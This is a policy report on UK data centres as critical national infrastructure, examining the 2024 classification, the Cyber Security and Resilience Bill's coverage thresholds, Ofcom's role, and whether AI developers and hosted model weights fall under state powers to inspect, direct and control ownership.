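# UK data centres as critical national infrastructure: state powers to inspect, direct and control ownership of hosted AI compute

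## Data centres, AI compute and the three sources of state power

A data centre is a building that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling, network connections and physical security. Banks, hospitals and government departments depend on these computers, as do artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which use thousands of specialised chips to train a model and more to run it for customers. In September 2024 the British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI), its term for assets and systems whose loss or compromise would badly harm essential services, national security or the working of the state. Ministers already had powers over who may buy data centre businesses, and have since asked Parliament for powers over how the larger sites operate.

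*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, divides data centres into four kinds. An enterprise data centre belongs to a single organisation, which runs it for its own purposes. In a co-location data centre, a specialist company runs the building and rents out space, usually to customers who bring their own machines. Hyperscale data centres are the very large facilities that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build. AI data centres have the power supply, cooling and equipment that AI development needs.

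These kinds of data centre overlap because some are defined by who owns the building and others by what goes on inside it. An AI company can rent a hall in a co-location building, and a hyperscale campus can devote half its floor space to AI chips. An official therefore can't tell from the kind of building who controls the AI running there.

### Who holds the keys, the chips and the weights

Hosting AI involves three distinct roles. The data centre operator runs the building, the cloud provider rents out computing, and the AI developer makes the model and runs it on the rented machines. "Hosted AI compute" means the chips and supporting systems that a company uses in this way, often without owning either the chips or the building.

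At a hypothetical co-location site west of London, the operator employs the guards, issues the passes and maintains the generators and cooling plant. A cloud provider leases two halls, fills them with racks of AI chips and manages them remotely. An AI developer in another country rents those chips for a year and loads its model's weights onto them. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone who copies them can run it. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

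Each company can do things that the others can't. The operator can let an inspector in or cut the power to a hall, but it can't log in to the machines and normally doesn't know what they are computing. The cloud provider can suspend the developer's account or disconnect a rack. Whether its staff could read the weights depends on the encryption and the hardware's access controls. The developer's staff may never have entered the building, but they can alter the model, delete it or move a copy to another country, and they know far more than the other two companies about what it can do.

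The number of companies involved varies. Google builds data centres, rents out computing and trains its own models, so one corporate group can fill all three roles. At other sites a finance company owns the chips and leases them to the cloud provider, adding a fourth party. Either way, a government order is only useful if it goes to a company that can carry it out. An operator could obey an order to stop a particular model by switching off a hall, but that would also cut off every other customer there.

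### How much capacity there is

The industry measures data centres by power rather than floor area, since the power supply limits how much equipment a site can run. Clark and colleagues put current UK capacity at about 2 gigawatts (GW), or 2,000 megawatts (MW), and report a government estimate that the country will need around 6 GW by 2030.

The 2 GW and 6 GW figures may not be comparable. The 2 GW covers data centres of every kind. The 6 GW comes from an October 2026 policy paper on what the Treasury expects of the industry, *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) as saying "6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030". If the 6 GW is for AI alone, total capacity would have to more than triple.

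The 2 GW figure is based on the maximum power a site can draw, including power for cooling and other overheads. Rated IT load, the measure that matters for the new legislation, counts only the power a site can supply to its computing equipment. The Covenant's target for new facilities is a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.3 or better, meaning that the whole site uses at most 1.3 units of energy for every unit that reaches the computers. At that ratio, a site drawing 100 MW supplies about 77 MW to its computing equipment.

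Much of the new capacity could end up in a few places. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas able to support data centres of more than 500 MW. A single site of that size would equal a quarter of the UK's current capacity. Such sites also employ few people for their size. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with room for up to ten data centres, that should directly create 400 permanent on-site jobs. An inspector visiting such a site would probably meet electricians and security staff, and few if any of the people who built the model.

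### Where the powers come from

This report refers throughout to three sources of state power. The CNI classification is a government decision that gives data centres priority in security planning and emergencies, but it creates no legal duty by itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Bill) would amend existing cyber security rules to bring larger data centres under a regulator, and would let ministers give binding orders on national security grounds. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act), in force since January 2022, lets ministers review acquisitions and, where they find a risk to national security, impose conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it.

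The powers are also of three kinds. Inspection means obtaining information, entering premises and testing whether a company meets its security duties. Direction means ordering a company to do something or stop doing it. Intervention in ownership means controlling who may acquire a company or its assets, and on what terms. The powers to inspect and direct come mainly from the Bill and the rules it amends, and the power to intervene in ownership comes from the NSI Act.

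The Covenant is voluntary, so it is not a fourth source of state power, though it covers the same buildings and one of its five tests is headed "Strengthen Britain's security". Sites that count as "strategic" and pass the tests get help with grid connections, and a company that doesn't want this help can ignore the Covenant.

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). Macfarlanes' *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill progresses through Parliament*, a law firm's guide, describes them as the present foundation of cyber security law for critical infrastructure and digital services. They implemented a European Union directive and stayed in force after Brexit. They apply to operators of essential services, which provide a listed service, such as electricity, drinking water, transport or healthcare, above a set threshold. They also apply to relevant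 digital service providers, which are cloud computing services, online marketplaces and search engines.

Both groups must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems they rely on, and must report serious incidents. Sector regulators supervise the essential services. The data protection regulator, the Information Commission (formerly the Information Commissioner's Office), supervises the digital providers.

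At the imaginary site west of London, the current regulations probably already cover the cloud provider. They do not cover the operator, because data centres are not on the list of essential services, and they have no category for AI developers as such. The Bill would close the gap for the operator by adding data centres to the list.

### Where the Bill stands

As of 6 December 2026, the Bill is close to becoming law but has not yet done so. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. According to UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), MPs debated its principles at second reading on 6 January 2026 and examined it in committee in February. It was then carried over into the next parliamentary session, which required a new print, dated 14 May. Its Commons stages ended with third reading on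 16 June.

The House of Lords gave the Bill its second reading on 14 July and began committee stage on 1 September. That stage was complete by 15 September, according to a government newsletter of that date (DCMS, 2026). Peers were due to debate further amendments on 26 October. According to the latest report, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December.

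The two Houses have therefore not yet agreed on one text. If the Lords accept what the Commons sent back, the Bill can go for Royal Assent, the formal step that turns it into an Act. If they don't, it returns to the Commons and keeps going back and forth until both Houses agree.

The Bill's text changed a good deal during its passage, so older commentary can mislead. In August the government proposed powers to stop companies in critical sectors from using particular technology suppliers, possibly without publicly naming the supplier (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). On 19 October it tabled another amendment, on AI-related cyber risks. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the move, argued that the new clause would reach AI companies anywhere in the world and that Parliament would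 have only one real chance to scrutinise it. Neither change appears in a law firm's summary from spring 2026 or in the government's marked-up copy of the NIS Regulations dated 17 June, which is otherwise the easiest way to see how the Bill amends them.

Some peers think the Bill is still too weak. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported on the findings of the Lords' National Resilience Committee, published eight days before the Commons vote in November. The committee wanted cyber security regulation to cover more organisations, and wanted regulators to have the staff and money to enforce it. By then the legislation had been in development for more than five years.

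### When it would start to bind anyone

The Bill will not bring data centres under regulation immediately on Royal Assent, because much of it depends on secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject these regulations but can't rewrite them. Some bring parts of the Act into force on a chosen date, which is called commencement. Others supply detail that the Act leaves open, such as what a company must do or report.

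The Bill leaves a lot to ministers. The government has sent Parliament three memoranda justifying the powers it wants to delegate. The latest, sent on 25 August 2026, covers its new amendments. A Lords committee that specialises in delegated powers reported on the Bill in July.

The timetable after Royal Assent is vague. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government has promised secondary legislation and a consultation with industry for the October amendment on AI, but gives no date for either. The likely order is Royal Assent, consultation, regulations and then a period for companies to prepare, and each step takes months. The detailed duties on data centre operators are therefore unlikely to apply until well into 2027, and could easily come later. Ministers could bring powers that need no further detail into force sooner.

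Until then, the unamended NIS Regulations and the NSI Act remain in force. A minister can call in the sale of a data centre company for review under the NSI Act, but has no regulator to send under the NIS Regulations if security at the company's buildings is poor.

### Which department is in charge

Official pages from 2026 differ because the government abolished the department that wrote the Bill, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while the Bill was going through Parliament. In June, UK Parliament still listed DSIT as the Bill's sponsor. A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department in July. In August, SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* included a warning that the upheaval might delay the Bill, but the Lords began their committee stage on it weeks later.

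The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) is now responsible for the Bill. Its cyber security director wrote in the September newsletter that the team had moved there, and referred to "our" Bill, although the web page carrying the newsletter still has DSIT's name at the top. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), an organisation chart from the same month, puts both cyber security and digital infrastructure in the department. The accompanying list of public bodies shows that responsibility for the Information Commission and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, moved there too. No unit on the chart has data centres in its name, so data centre policy in general most likely sits with digital infrastructure.

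Other departments are responsible for related areas. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigns the Investment Security Unit, which handles NSI Act cases, to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. The Treasury published the Covenant. One minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, sits in both DCMS and DBIST, according to Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026). In September, it was still not settled where some smaller parts of DSIT would go, and the government told a Commons committee that it hoped to finish the transfers by the end of that month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

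The reshuffle matters more in practice than in law. British statutes generally give powers to "the Secretary of State", meaning any minister of that rank, so a power can move between departments without Parliament rewriting the Act. The practical difficulty is coordination between departments. If a foreign buyer bid for a poorly secured data centre full of AI chips, DBIST would review the purchase, DCMS would be responsible for the cyber security rules, and the government's experts on AI models would be in the Cabinet Office.

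## What the September 2024 classification changed

The CNI classification is the only one of the three sources of state power over data centres that doesn't rest on legislation. Officials apply a definition, and a minister announces the result. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security, publishes the full definition on its website in *Contact Us* (2025). A site qualifies if the possible harm to essential services is major, counting economic and social effects and any significant loss of life, or if the possible harm to national security, defence or the functioning of the state is significant. Probability isn't part of the test, so a site can qualify even if nobody expects it to fail.

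Each sector, such as energy or water, has a lead government department, which decides what in the sector meets the definition. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes a common method in its *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer*. Departments collect information on what is critical in their sectors, and officials can explore the results in a shared tool. The Cabinet Office coordinates the system. In 2019 it was commissioning a yearly security and resilience plan from every lead department, according to its *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019).

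The government added data centres to the list of critical national infrastructure without a vote in Parliament. In a written ministerial statement, *Data and Digital Infrastructure*, Chris Bryant (2024) told MPs that the government was designating data infrastructure that day, and cited no statutory power for doing so. Bryant placed it under the existing structures led by the Cabinet Office, as a sub-sector of communications, with DSIT as the department responsible. NPSA lists data centres as a separate sector, on a page that gives the number of sectors as 13 but names 14. Because no Act fixes the list, whether data centres are a sector or a sub-sector probably matters only for how departments divide their work.

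DCMS has most likely inherited DSIT's role as lead department, but responsibility for getting new data centres built seems to have gone to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The contact details in DBIST's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) include a Data Centre Growth Policy Team in that department.

### The announcement

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the designation of data centres as CNI on 12 September 2024, the first new designation since space and defence in 2015. He argued in the UK government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, that CNI status would allow industry and government to cooperate better against cyber criminals and unexpected events. He also linked the change to economic growth. On the same day, the government welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion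 data centre in Hertfordshire, which Kyle called a vote of confidence in the government's plans.

Kyle's main example of the danger was the CrowdStrike incident earlier that summer, which disrupted software at 60% of GP practices. It was an odd example, because the incident happened when a faulty update from the security software company crashed Windows computers around the world, and better protection for data centre buildings would not have prevented it.

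The government offered the industry a dedicated team of senior officials, who would watch for threats, give companies priority access to the NCSC and other security agencies, and coordinate access to the emergency services during an incident. The government said it would intervene to limit the damage to appointments and operations if attackers hit a data centre holding NHS records, but it didn't say what would happen if the operator disagreed with its plan.

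A note at the end of the press release extended the classification to cloud companies that use the buildings, naming Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so data centre operators and cloud providers are both part of the sub-sector. It is less clear whether AI developers are. Bryant mentioned AI only as a reason the country would need more capacity, and the data the government promised to protect were phone photos, patient records and financial information. Neither Kyle nor Bryant mentioned AI chips or model weights.

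### The consultations of 2022 to 2024

The Conservative government that lost office in July 2024 had been working towards regulating data centres for several years. Its National Data Strategy of 2020 promised a stronger framework for managing risks to data infrastructure. In 2022 it asked operators, cloud companies, customers and security experts what risks they faced and how they were managing them. The UK government's *Views sought to boost the security of UK data centres* said the answers would help it decide whether the industry needed more support or management. The call for views closed on 7 August 2022, two weeks later than planned, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation on data storage and processing infrastructure security and resilience closed*.

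NPSA and the NCSC also examined a sample of data centres, partly through voluntary audits. DSIT's subsequent consultation, *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (14 December 2023), reported generally high standards but also gaps and inconsistencies.

DSIT argued for regulation because an operator's losses from a serious failure could be much smaller than the country's. A co-location company may install only the protection its customers ask for. It may also treat an extreme event as "force majeure", meaning outside its liability, and so see no reason to spend money preparing for it. These choices make commercial sense for one company, but they leave the country exposed if a heatwave or coordinated attack affects many sites at once. The risks DSIT listed also included cyber attacks, insiders, power failures, and ownership or control by people seeking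 to harm the UK.

DSIT estimated that around 170 companies ran at least 250 co-location sites, but it couldn't give exact numbers because operators didn't have to register. It also had no power to demand information, which limited the evidence for its proposals.

DSIT proposed a new statutory framework for data centres that serve other organisations. Operators would have to register, manage security risks and report significant incidents, and a regulator would enforce the rules. DSIT said only that it would explore CNI designation, as part of its work on voluntary measures and support for industry.

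The consultation closed in February 2024, and Labour came to power that July. The new government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill within weeks, but it could classify data centres first because the classification didn't have to go through Parliament.

### What the classification does not do

The September 2024 classification did not change data centre operators' legal duties. In the August 2025 edition of its briefing, the House of Commons Library advised MPs that critical national infrastructure (CNI) designation does not in itself introduce any new requirements for data centres. Operators still needed no licence and had no regulator of their own, though general laws such as data protection law continued to apply.

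The classification also gives officials no right to enter a site and no power to issue orders. In English law, officials need legal authority to enter private property against the owner's wishes, and a written statement to Parliament doesn't give them that authority. The new data infrastructure team could ask to visit a site, but the operator could refuse.

Little had changed a year later, as a parliamentary answer about OpenAI shows. In October 2025, an MP asked whether OpenAI's UK data storage facilities would be subject to routine government security audits. Replying in *OpenAI* (2025), the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, cited no existing power to carry out such audits. Narayan said the government expected to regulate the sector through the Bill, and that this would cover OpenAI's operations in co-location sites that fell within the new rules.

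### Which data centres count

The official definition of CNI suggests that the September 2024 classification did not cover every data centre, although the government's press release referred to "UK data centres" without exception. NPSA describes CNI as a subset of national infrastructure and says that a system must meet the definition before a department can classify it. Orvanta Open College's *What is national infrastructure?*, a training page, states that the 2024 decision did not make every data centre a critical asset and that the list of critical assets is not public. A training provider is a weak source for this, but NPSA's advice is consistent with the list being unpublished. NPSA tells organisations that think they are responsible for CNI to approach their lead department, which would be unnecessary if they could check a public list.

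The House of Commons Library reports that, before 2024, the government had already designated some data centres with sensitive data on a case-by-case basis. It seems most likely that Kyle's announcement made data centres a recognised category, with its own team of officials, and that each site must still meet the test to count as a critical asset.

Keeping the list secret makes sense, since an attacker could use it to choose targets. But it also means a council, a customer or an AI developer can't check whether a particular building is on it.

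An official applying the test to an AI site would need to know what its chips were doing, and the classification gives nobody the power to find out. If the developer at the site west of London used its rented chips only to train a new model, a week-long power failure would delay the model but would not stop any hospital or bank from working, so the site would be unlikely to qualify for its role in essential services. It might still qualify on national security grounds if the model could help someone mount serious cyber attacks, because a thief who copied the weights would gain that ability. A hall that runs a finished model for hospitals could qualify for its role in essential services, because an outage there could interrupt treatment, even if the model were freely available and not worth stealing.

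According to the House of Commons Library, CNI sites are exempt from the planned emergency power cuts that grid operators use when demand threatens to exceed supply. If an AI campus drawing hundreds of megawatts were exempt, it would benefit considerably, but other customers would have to bear more of the cuts. It is unclear whether a data centre qualifies merely by belonging to the sub-sector.

### Security advice and planning decisions

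NPSA and the NCSC are advisers, so companies can choose whether to follow their guidance. *Data Centre Security*, NPSA's summary of the agencies' joint guidance, tells owners to assume that attackers will eventually get into their systems, and to prepare to detect them and limit the damage. Separate guidance for customers suggests questions to ask an operator, such as whether it has backup power. The agencies first published joint guidance in March 2022, two and a half years before the classification, which gave companies higher priority for help.

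The classification has probably had more effect on planning. As Clark and colleagues explain, councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres when deciding planning applications. Developers can also ask to use the regime for nationally significant infrastructure projects, in which a minister decides instead of the council. A minister cited the CNI designation in support when asking Parliament to approve regulations for this in November 2025, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025).

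*Planning Data Centres in the UK*, by the law firm Travers Smith, argues that this framing matters when a project meets local opposition, because decision-makers must weigh residents' concerns against clear statements of national need. The weight given to national need comes from planning policy, though, and the CNI label only helps to justify it. The label is less useful on technical questions. *What the critical infrastructure label means for data centre flood risk*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, finds "not much" guidance on flood risk in the 2024 announcement.

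Ministers have not yet settled the planning policy for the largest projects. DBIST's consultation on its draft national policy statement runs until 8 January 2027. A committee of MPs began its scrutiny with a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence*, 2026).

### A signal to investors or a step towards regulation

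Some commentators saw the classification mainly as a message to investors. *UK Data Centres Designated As 'Critical National Infrastructure'* (2025), by the law firm Baker Botts, is subtitled "Supporting The Conditions For Investor Confidence". Plenty of evidence supports this reading. Kyle paired the announcement with the Hertfordshire investment, and Bryant told MPs that the measures would give confidence to investors and the public. The data centre company Equinix and the trade body techUK both welcomed the decision in the government's press release, unsurprisingly, since it offered their industry help and required nothing in return.

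The law firm Mishcon de Reya welcomed the classification in *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* (2024), but said it largely formalised what most people already assumed. The firm also called the claim that the classification would protect data centres from cyber attacks "somewhat optimistic", an assessment the House of Commons Library quoted to MPs.

The Library noted that other commentators took the classification as a sign that more regulation was "on the horizon". They were right, but the classification can't have been the origin of that regulation, since DSIT had proposed a full statutory regime nine months earlier. The classification may have helped to settle which law would be used, as DSIT had designed its proposals to fit into either existing legislation or a new Act. In September 2024 the government described the coming Bill as a way to make providers of essential infrastructure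 protect their supply chains, and did not mention regulating data centres through it. By April 2025 it was openly considering doing so, and in October Narayan told Parliament that the planned oversight was "in recognition of" CNI status.

The investor reading therefore fits the announcement itself better, but the classification later served as an argument for regulation that officials already wanted. It was useful to ministers because they would have found it hard to explain why data centres ranked with water and energy but had no security regulator. They still needed legislation for any control. When an MP asked what protections and ownership safeguards would apply to large-scale AI infrastructure, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, mentioned the classification first, but the minister had to rely on the Bill for regulatory oversight and the NSI Act for the power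 to block a purchase.

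## Which data centres and companies the Bill would regulate

Unlike the CNI classification, clause 4 of the Bill has a measurable test for which data centres it covers, based mainly on how much electricity a site can supply to its computers. The clause adds "data infrastructure" to the sectors in the NIS Regulations and makes providing a large enough data centre an essential service. Any company that provides one would become an operator of an essential service, with security duties and a regulator that can inspect it.

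### What counts as a data centre

The Bill as introduced defines a data centre service as providing a physical structure with space to house, connect and run IT equipment. The structure must also come with supporting infrastructure, meaning at least one of a power supply, environmental controls such as cooling, security systems, or systems that keep the site running when something fails.

The definition does not depend on what the computers are used for. AI chips count in the same way as email servers, so a regulator could decide whether the rules cover a site without learning what runs there. The drawback is that the Bill has no separate category for sites that hold valuable AI models, so a site storing the weights of an advanced model has the same status as one storing personal photos if their power supplies match.

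A "structure" can be a building, part of a building or a group of structures. The clause has no test for when to add buildings together, so some sites are hard to measure. Suppose a company runs three neighbouring buildings that can each supply 0.5 MW to computers. Each is below the 1 MW threshold for commercial sites, but their combined capacity is above it. Shared power and shared guards would be good reasons to treat the three as one data centre, and the regulator will probably need to issue guidance on this. The question hardly matters for a large AI campus, where any single building would pass the threshold.

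The law firm Gowling WLG reads the definition as excluding small server rooms and buildings that weren't designed as data centres. Most server rooms would fall outside the definition anyway because they use too little power. But the clause doesn't require a purpose-built site, so a converted warehouse with enough electricity and cooling would probably count.

### The 1 MW and 10 MW thresholds

The Bill would cover a data centre that serves other organisations if its rated IT load is at least 1 MW. The threshold for an enterprise data centre is 10 MW. MPs did not change either figure in committee, and by late August 2026 the government had not proposed changing them.

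A single rack of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so fewer than ten racks can reach 1 MW. Almost any commercial site built for AI would therefore be in scope.

The Bill defines rated IT load as the maximum power available for IT equipment in the data centre. The government's factsheet, *Data centres* (2026), describes it as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. A new hall that can supply 1.2 MW but is only a third full, using about 0.4 MW, could therefore be above the threshold under the Bill's definition but below it under the factsheet's. The Bill's wording would prevail, so the operator should probably expect regulation from the start.

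A data centre counts as enterprise only if its sole purpose is to provide IT services for the business of the company that owns or manages it. If the owner of an 8 MW enterprise site rented one spare room to an outside customer, the site would no longer meet this test. The 1 MW threshold would then apply, and the whole 8 MW would count towards it.

It is less clear whether the Bill would cover an 8 MW site that an AI developer owns and uses to answer questions from paying customers. The developer could argue that the computers serve only its own business, since it doesn't rent them out. The regulator could reply that the customers are receiving the IT service. A site above 10 MW would be in scope either way.

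Gowling WLG explains the higher threshold by saying that a failure at a small enterprise site is less likely to affect services that many people and businesses use. The main case study in the government's factsheet does not fit this reasoning well. In July 2022, two data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas' NHS trust in London failed in a heatwave, which took down most clinical IT at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. The trust ran the data centres itself, and they were almost certainly far smaller than 10 MW, so Clause 4 would not have covered them. However, large NHS trusts already have duties under the NIS Regulations as healthcare providers, so the computers that hospitals rely on are still regulated.

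DSIT's 2023 estimate of about 170 co-location companies gives a rough idea of how many commercial operators the Bill might affect, though some of their sites are below 1 MW and other sites have opened since. According to the factsheet, ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of live capacity, so the regulator could reach most of the market by dealing with those few firms.

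### Government data centres

Clause 5 applies the same rules to data centres that the government runs or that others run on its behalf. It exempts services provided by MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, and commercial services provided on the government's behalf to store, process or transmit material classified as secret or top secret.

The second exception applies only "to the extent that" a service meets those conditions, so if a company used one hall for top secret government work and rented the rest of the building to ordinary customers, the rest should stay in scope. The Conservative spokesperson, Ben Spencer, asked about sites with both public and private customers when the Commons committee debated the clause on 5 February 2026. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Narayan believed such a site would be covered but offered to confirm this in writing.

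Narayan justified the exceptions by saying that other rules already govern these services and that the two sets could conflict. An AI model that a contractor runs on top secret material would therefore fall outside this regime, even if the contractor used the same kind of building and chips as a regulated site.

### Companies based abroad

Many of the companies that run or use British data centres are headquartered abroad. Clause 3 makes clear that a company can be an operator of an essential service whether or not it is established in the UK, as long as it supplies the service here. An American company with a 50 MW site in Slough would have the same status as a British company with a similar site.

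Whether the Bill covers a data centre depends more on where the building is than on where its customers are. The threshold applies to a data centre service "in the United Kingdom", and the service consists of providing a physical structure. The Bill therefore probably does not cover a data centre in Norway that hosts a British company's AI model, even if all the model's users live in Britain.

The rule for cloud providers is broader. The regulations apply to them if they provide their service in the UK, wherever they are established, and the definition of a cloud service expressly includes services that run on machines in several locations. If a foreign cloud company sold computing to British customers from the Norwegian site, the Bill could cover the cloud company but not the owner of the building.

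### Why Ofcom became the regulator

The Bill originally made the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology and Ofcom joint regulators of data centres. According to Gowling WLG's summary, the Secretary of State's department (DSIT) would have decided which operators came under the regime and set its framework, while Ofcom would have received incident reports, carried out inspections and enforced the rules.

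Data centre companies objected that having two regulators would complicate the system and make accountability less clear. Narayan accepted the criticism and proposed amendments 11 and 12, which removed the Secretary of State as a regulator, leaving only Ofcom. The committee agreed to both without a vote on 5 February. Five months later, the Prime Minister abolished DSIT, the Secretary of State's department.

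Ofcom was a natural choice because it already regulates telecoms companies and supervises some internet infrastructure under the NIS Regulations, but it may struggle to do the job well. Spencer reminded the committee that Ofcom and other regulators had said they struggled to recruit skilled cyber security staff, and asked whether Ofcom would have enough resources. Narayan pointed to government training programmes and the Bill's provisions for recovering costs from industry. Charging companies would help pay for inspectors, but it wouldn't immediately increase the number of people qualified to do the work.

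Ofcom was made sole regulator, but ministers would still write the code of practice, set strategic priorities and hold separate national security powers. The national security powers can also apply to some companies outside the regulated group.

### Companies that rent out AI chips

Ofcom would regulate the provision of data centre buildings, while the Information Commission would remain responsible for cloud providers. A company that sells cloud computing from its own data centre could therefore answer to both. The Bill prevents some overlap by providing that a data centre service is not also a "managed service", another category it creates.

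Renting out AI chips counts as cloud computing only if the service meets the definition in clause 7. Customers must have remote, on-demand access to a scalable, elastic and shareable pool of computing resources, without the provider having to set up each request. Amendment 13, which the Commons committee accepted, defines each term. A pool is scalable if the provider can allocate resources flexibly as demand changes, and elastic if customers' resources can grow and shrink quickly with their workload. It is shareable if several users have access to a service running on the same equipment, with separate processing for each.

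A company that rents chips by the hour to hundreds of customers clearly fits this definition. The cloud provider at the imaginary site west of London is a harder case, because it has rented a fixed set of chips to one AI developer for a year. The developer doesn't share those chips and may not be able to expand or reduce its use at short notice. If the provider also sells ordinary cloud services, it would still be regulated, but it could argue that its duties don't cover the machines it rents to the developer.

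The provider might then fall into the new category of managed service provider, which the Information Commission would also regulate. A managed service provider has a contract to manage a customer's IT systems on a continuing basis, and must connect to systems that the customer relies on. A company that remotely monitors and repairs the developer's rented cluster could meet this test, but a finance company that only owns the chips and collects payments would not.

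Small firms are exempt from both categories. The Bill uses an EU definition of a small company, which is one with fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Renting out AI chips takes few employees but a lot of money, so a successful company would soon outgrow the exemption, while a new one could own expensive chips and still have low enough turnover to be exempt. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan conceded that size is not "a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, and said that regulators could cover important smaller companies as critical suppliers.

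### Critical suppliers

Clause 12 lets a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier if the company directly supplies a regulated organisation and a cyber incident at the company could disrupt essential services. The disruption must be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or on everyday life in at least part of the UK. The regulator decides company by company.

The power to designate a supplier belongs to whichever regulator oversees its customer. The water regulator could designate a small data centre that hosts a water company's control systems, and Ofcom could designate one that supplies a larger data centre. Different regulators may therefore reach different conclusions about similar suppliers.

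Peers disagreed about how far this power should extend. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending it to companies that supply an essential service through intermediaries. Under their version, a regulator could designate a company that supplies chips or software to a hospital's cloud provider.

Lord Ravensdale's amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would have narrowed regulators' power to designate companies. It would have stopped them designating a company solely because it supplied one essential service, and required them to consider how many services depended on the company and how easily customers could replace it. This test would suit a cloud company that serves half the country's banks, but it could exclude a small data centre on which a single large hospital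 depends.

### Whether the Bill covers AI developers

An AI developer that rents computing power to train a model, and doesn't yet offer the model to anyone, appears to have no duties under these categories because it doesn't provide a data centre, sell cloud computing or manage other companies' IT systems.

Renting capacity does not make the developer a critical supplier either, because the power in clause 12 applies to companies that supply regulated organisations, and the developer is a customer. At the site west of London, the developer could hold the most valuable asset in the building but have no duty under the Bill to protect it.

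An AI developer could count as a cloud provider once it sells access to its finished model in the UK, even if it rents all its machines. The definition of cloud computing includes software among the resources that customers can share. Customers can use a hosted model remotely and whenever they like, and the developer runs many customers' requests on the same chips while keeping them separate.

The Bill doesn't expressly say whether its definition of a relevant digital service includes generative AI models, such as large language models and AI agents. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on technology regulation, tabled an amendment to clause 7 to find out. It would have added "an AI product or service" to the definition, alongside online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. This was a probing amendment, which is meant to make the government explain its position.

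In the Commons in February, the Conservative MP Alison Griffiths warned that AI could soon outdate a definition tied too closely to current cloud technology. Narayan replied that by describing broad features rather than specific types of resource, "we capture both commercial cloud and AI deployments". This supports the view that the rules could cover a model offered to customers online. That support doesn't extend to a model still in training or used only inside the company that built it, because the definition excludes services that a company runs solely for itself.

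A developer could also become a critical supplier by selling its model to an essential service. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the Bill. This is plausible when an energy company has a contract with the developer and relies on the model to keep electricity flowing. It is much less convincing when the company has downloaded a free open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, because the developer may not know the company is using it, which makes it hard to call this direct supply.

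The government paid more attention to AI developers in the autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that the country could not rely only on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology, and that the government was considering how the Bill could better protect essential services. A week later, the government tabled its amendment on AI. Telecompaper says the amendment is meant to establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith describes broader powers, with ministers gaining wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their models. The two accounts are compatible, since investigating an incident may require access to the model involved. But Smith's example depends on an essential service using the model, which suggests that the amendment would not regulate every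 developer simply for training or owning one.

Part 3 of the Bill lets ministers specify more activities for regulation without a new Act and choose a regulator for each. They could try to use this power to regulate AI developers directly, but they would need to show that AI development counted as an essential activity. That would be easier for a model that hospitals use every day than for one still in training.

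### Three example sites

The first example is a 0.8 MW data centre that rents space to several customers. It falls below the 1 MW threshold, so its operator would have no automatic duties. A regulator could designate the operator as a critical supplier if it hosted important systems for a hospital or water company. If its only customer were an AI developer training a model, there would probably be no essential service to justify designating it. The site could still store the weights of a very advanced model, since storing them takes little power.

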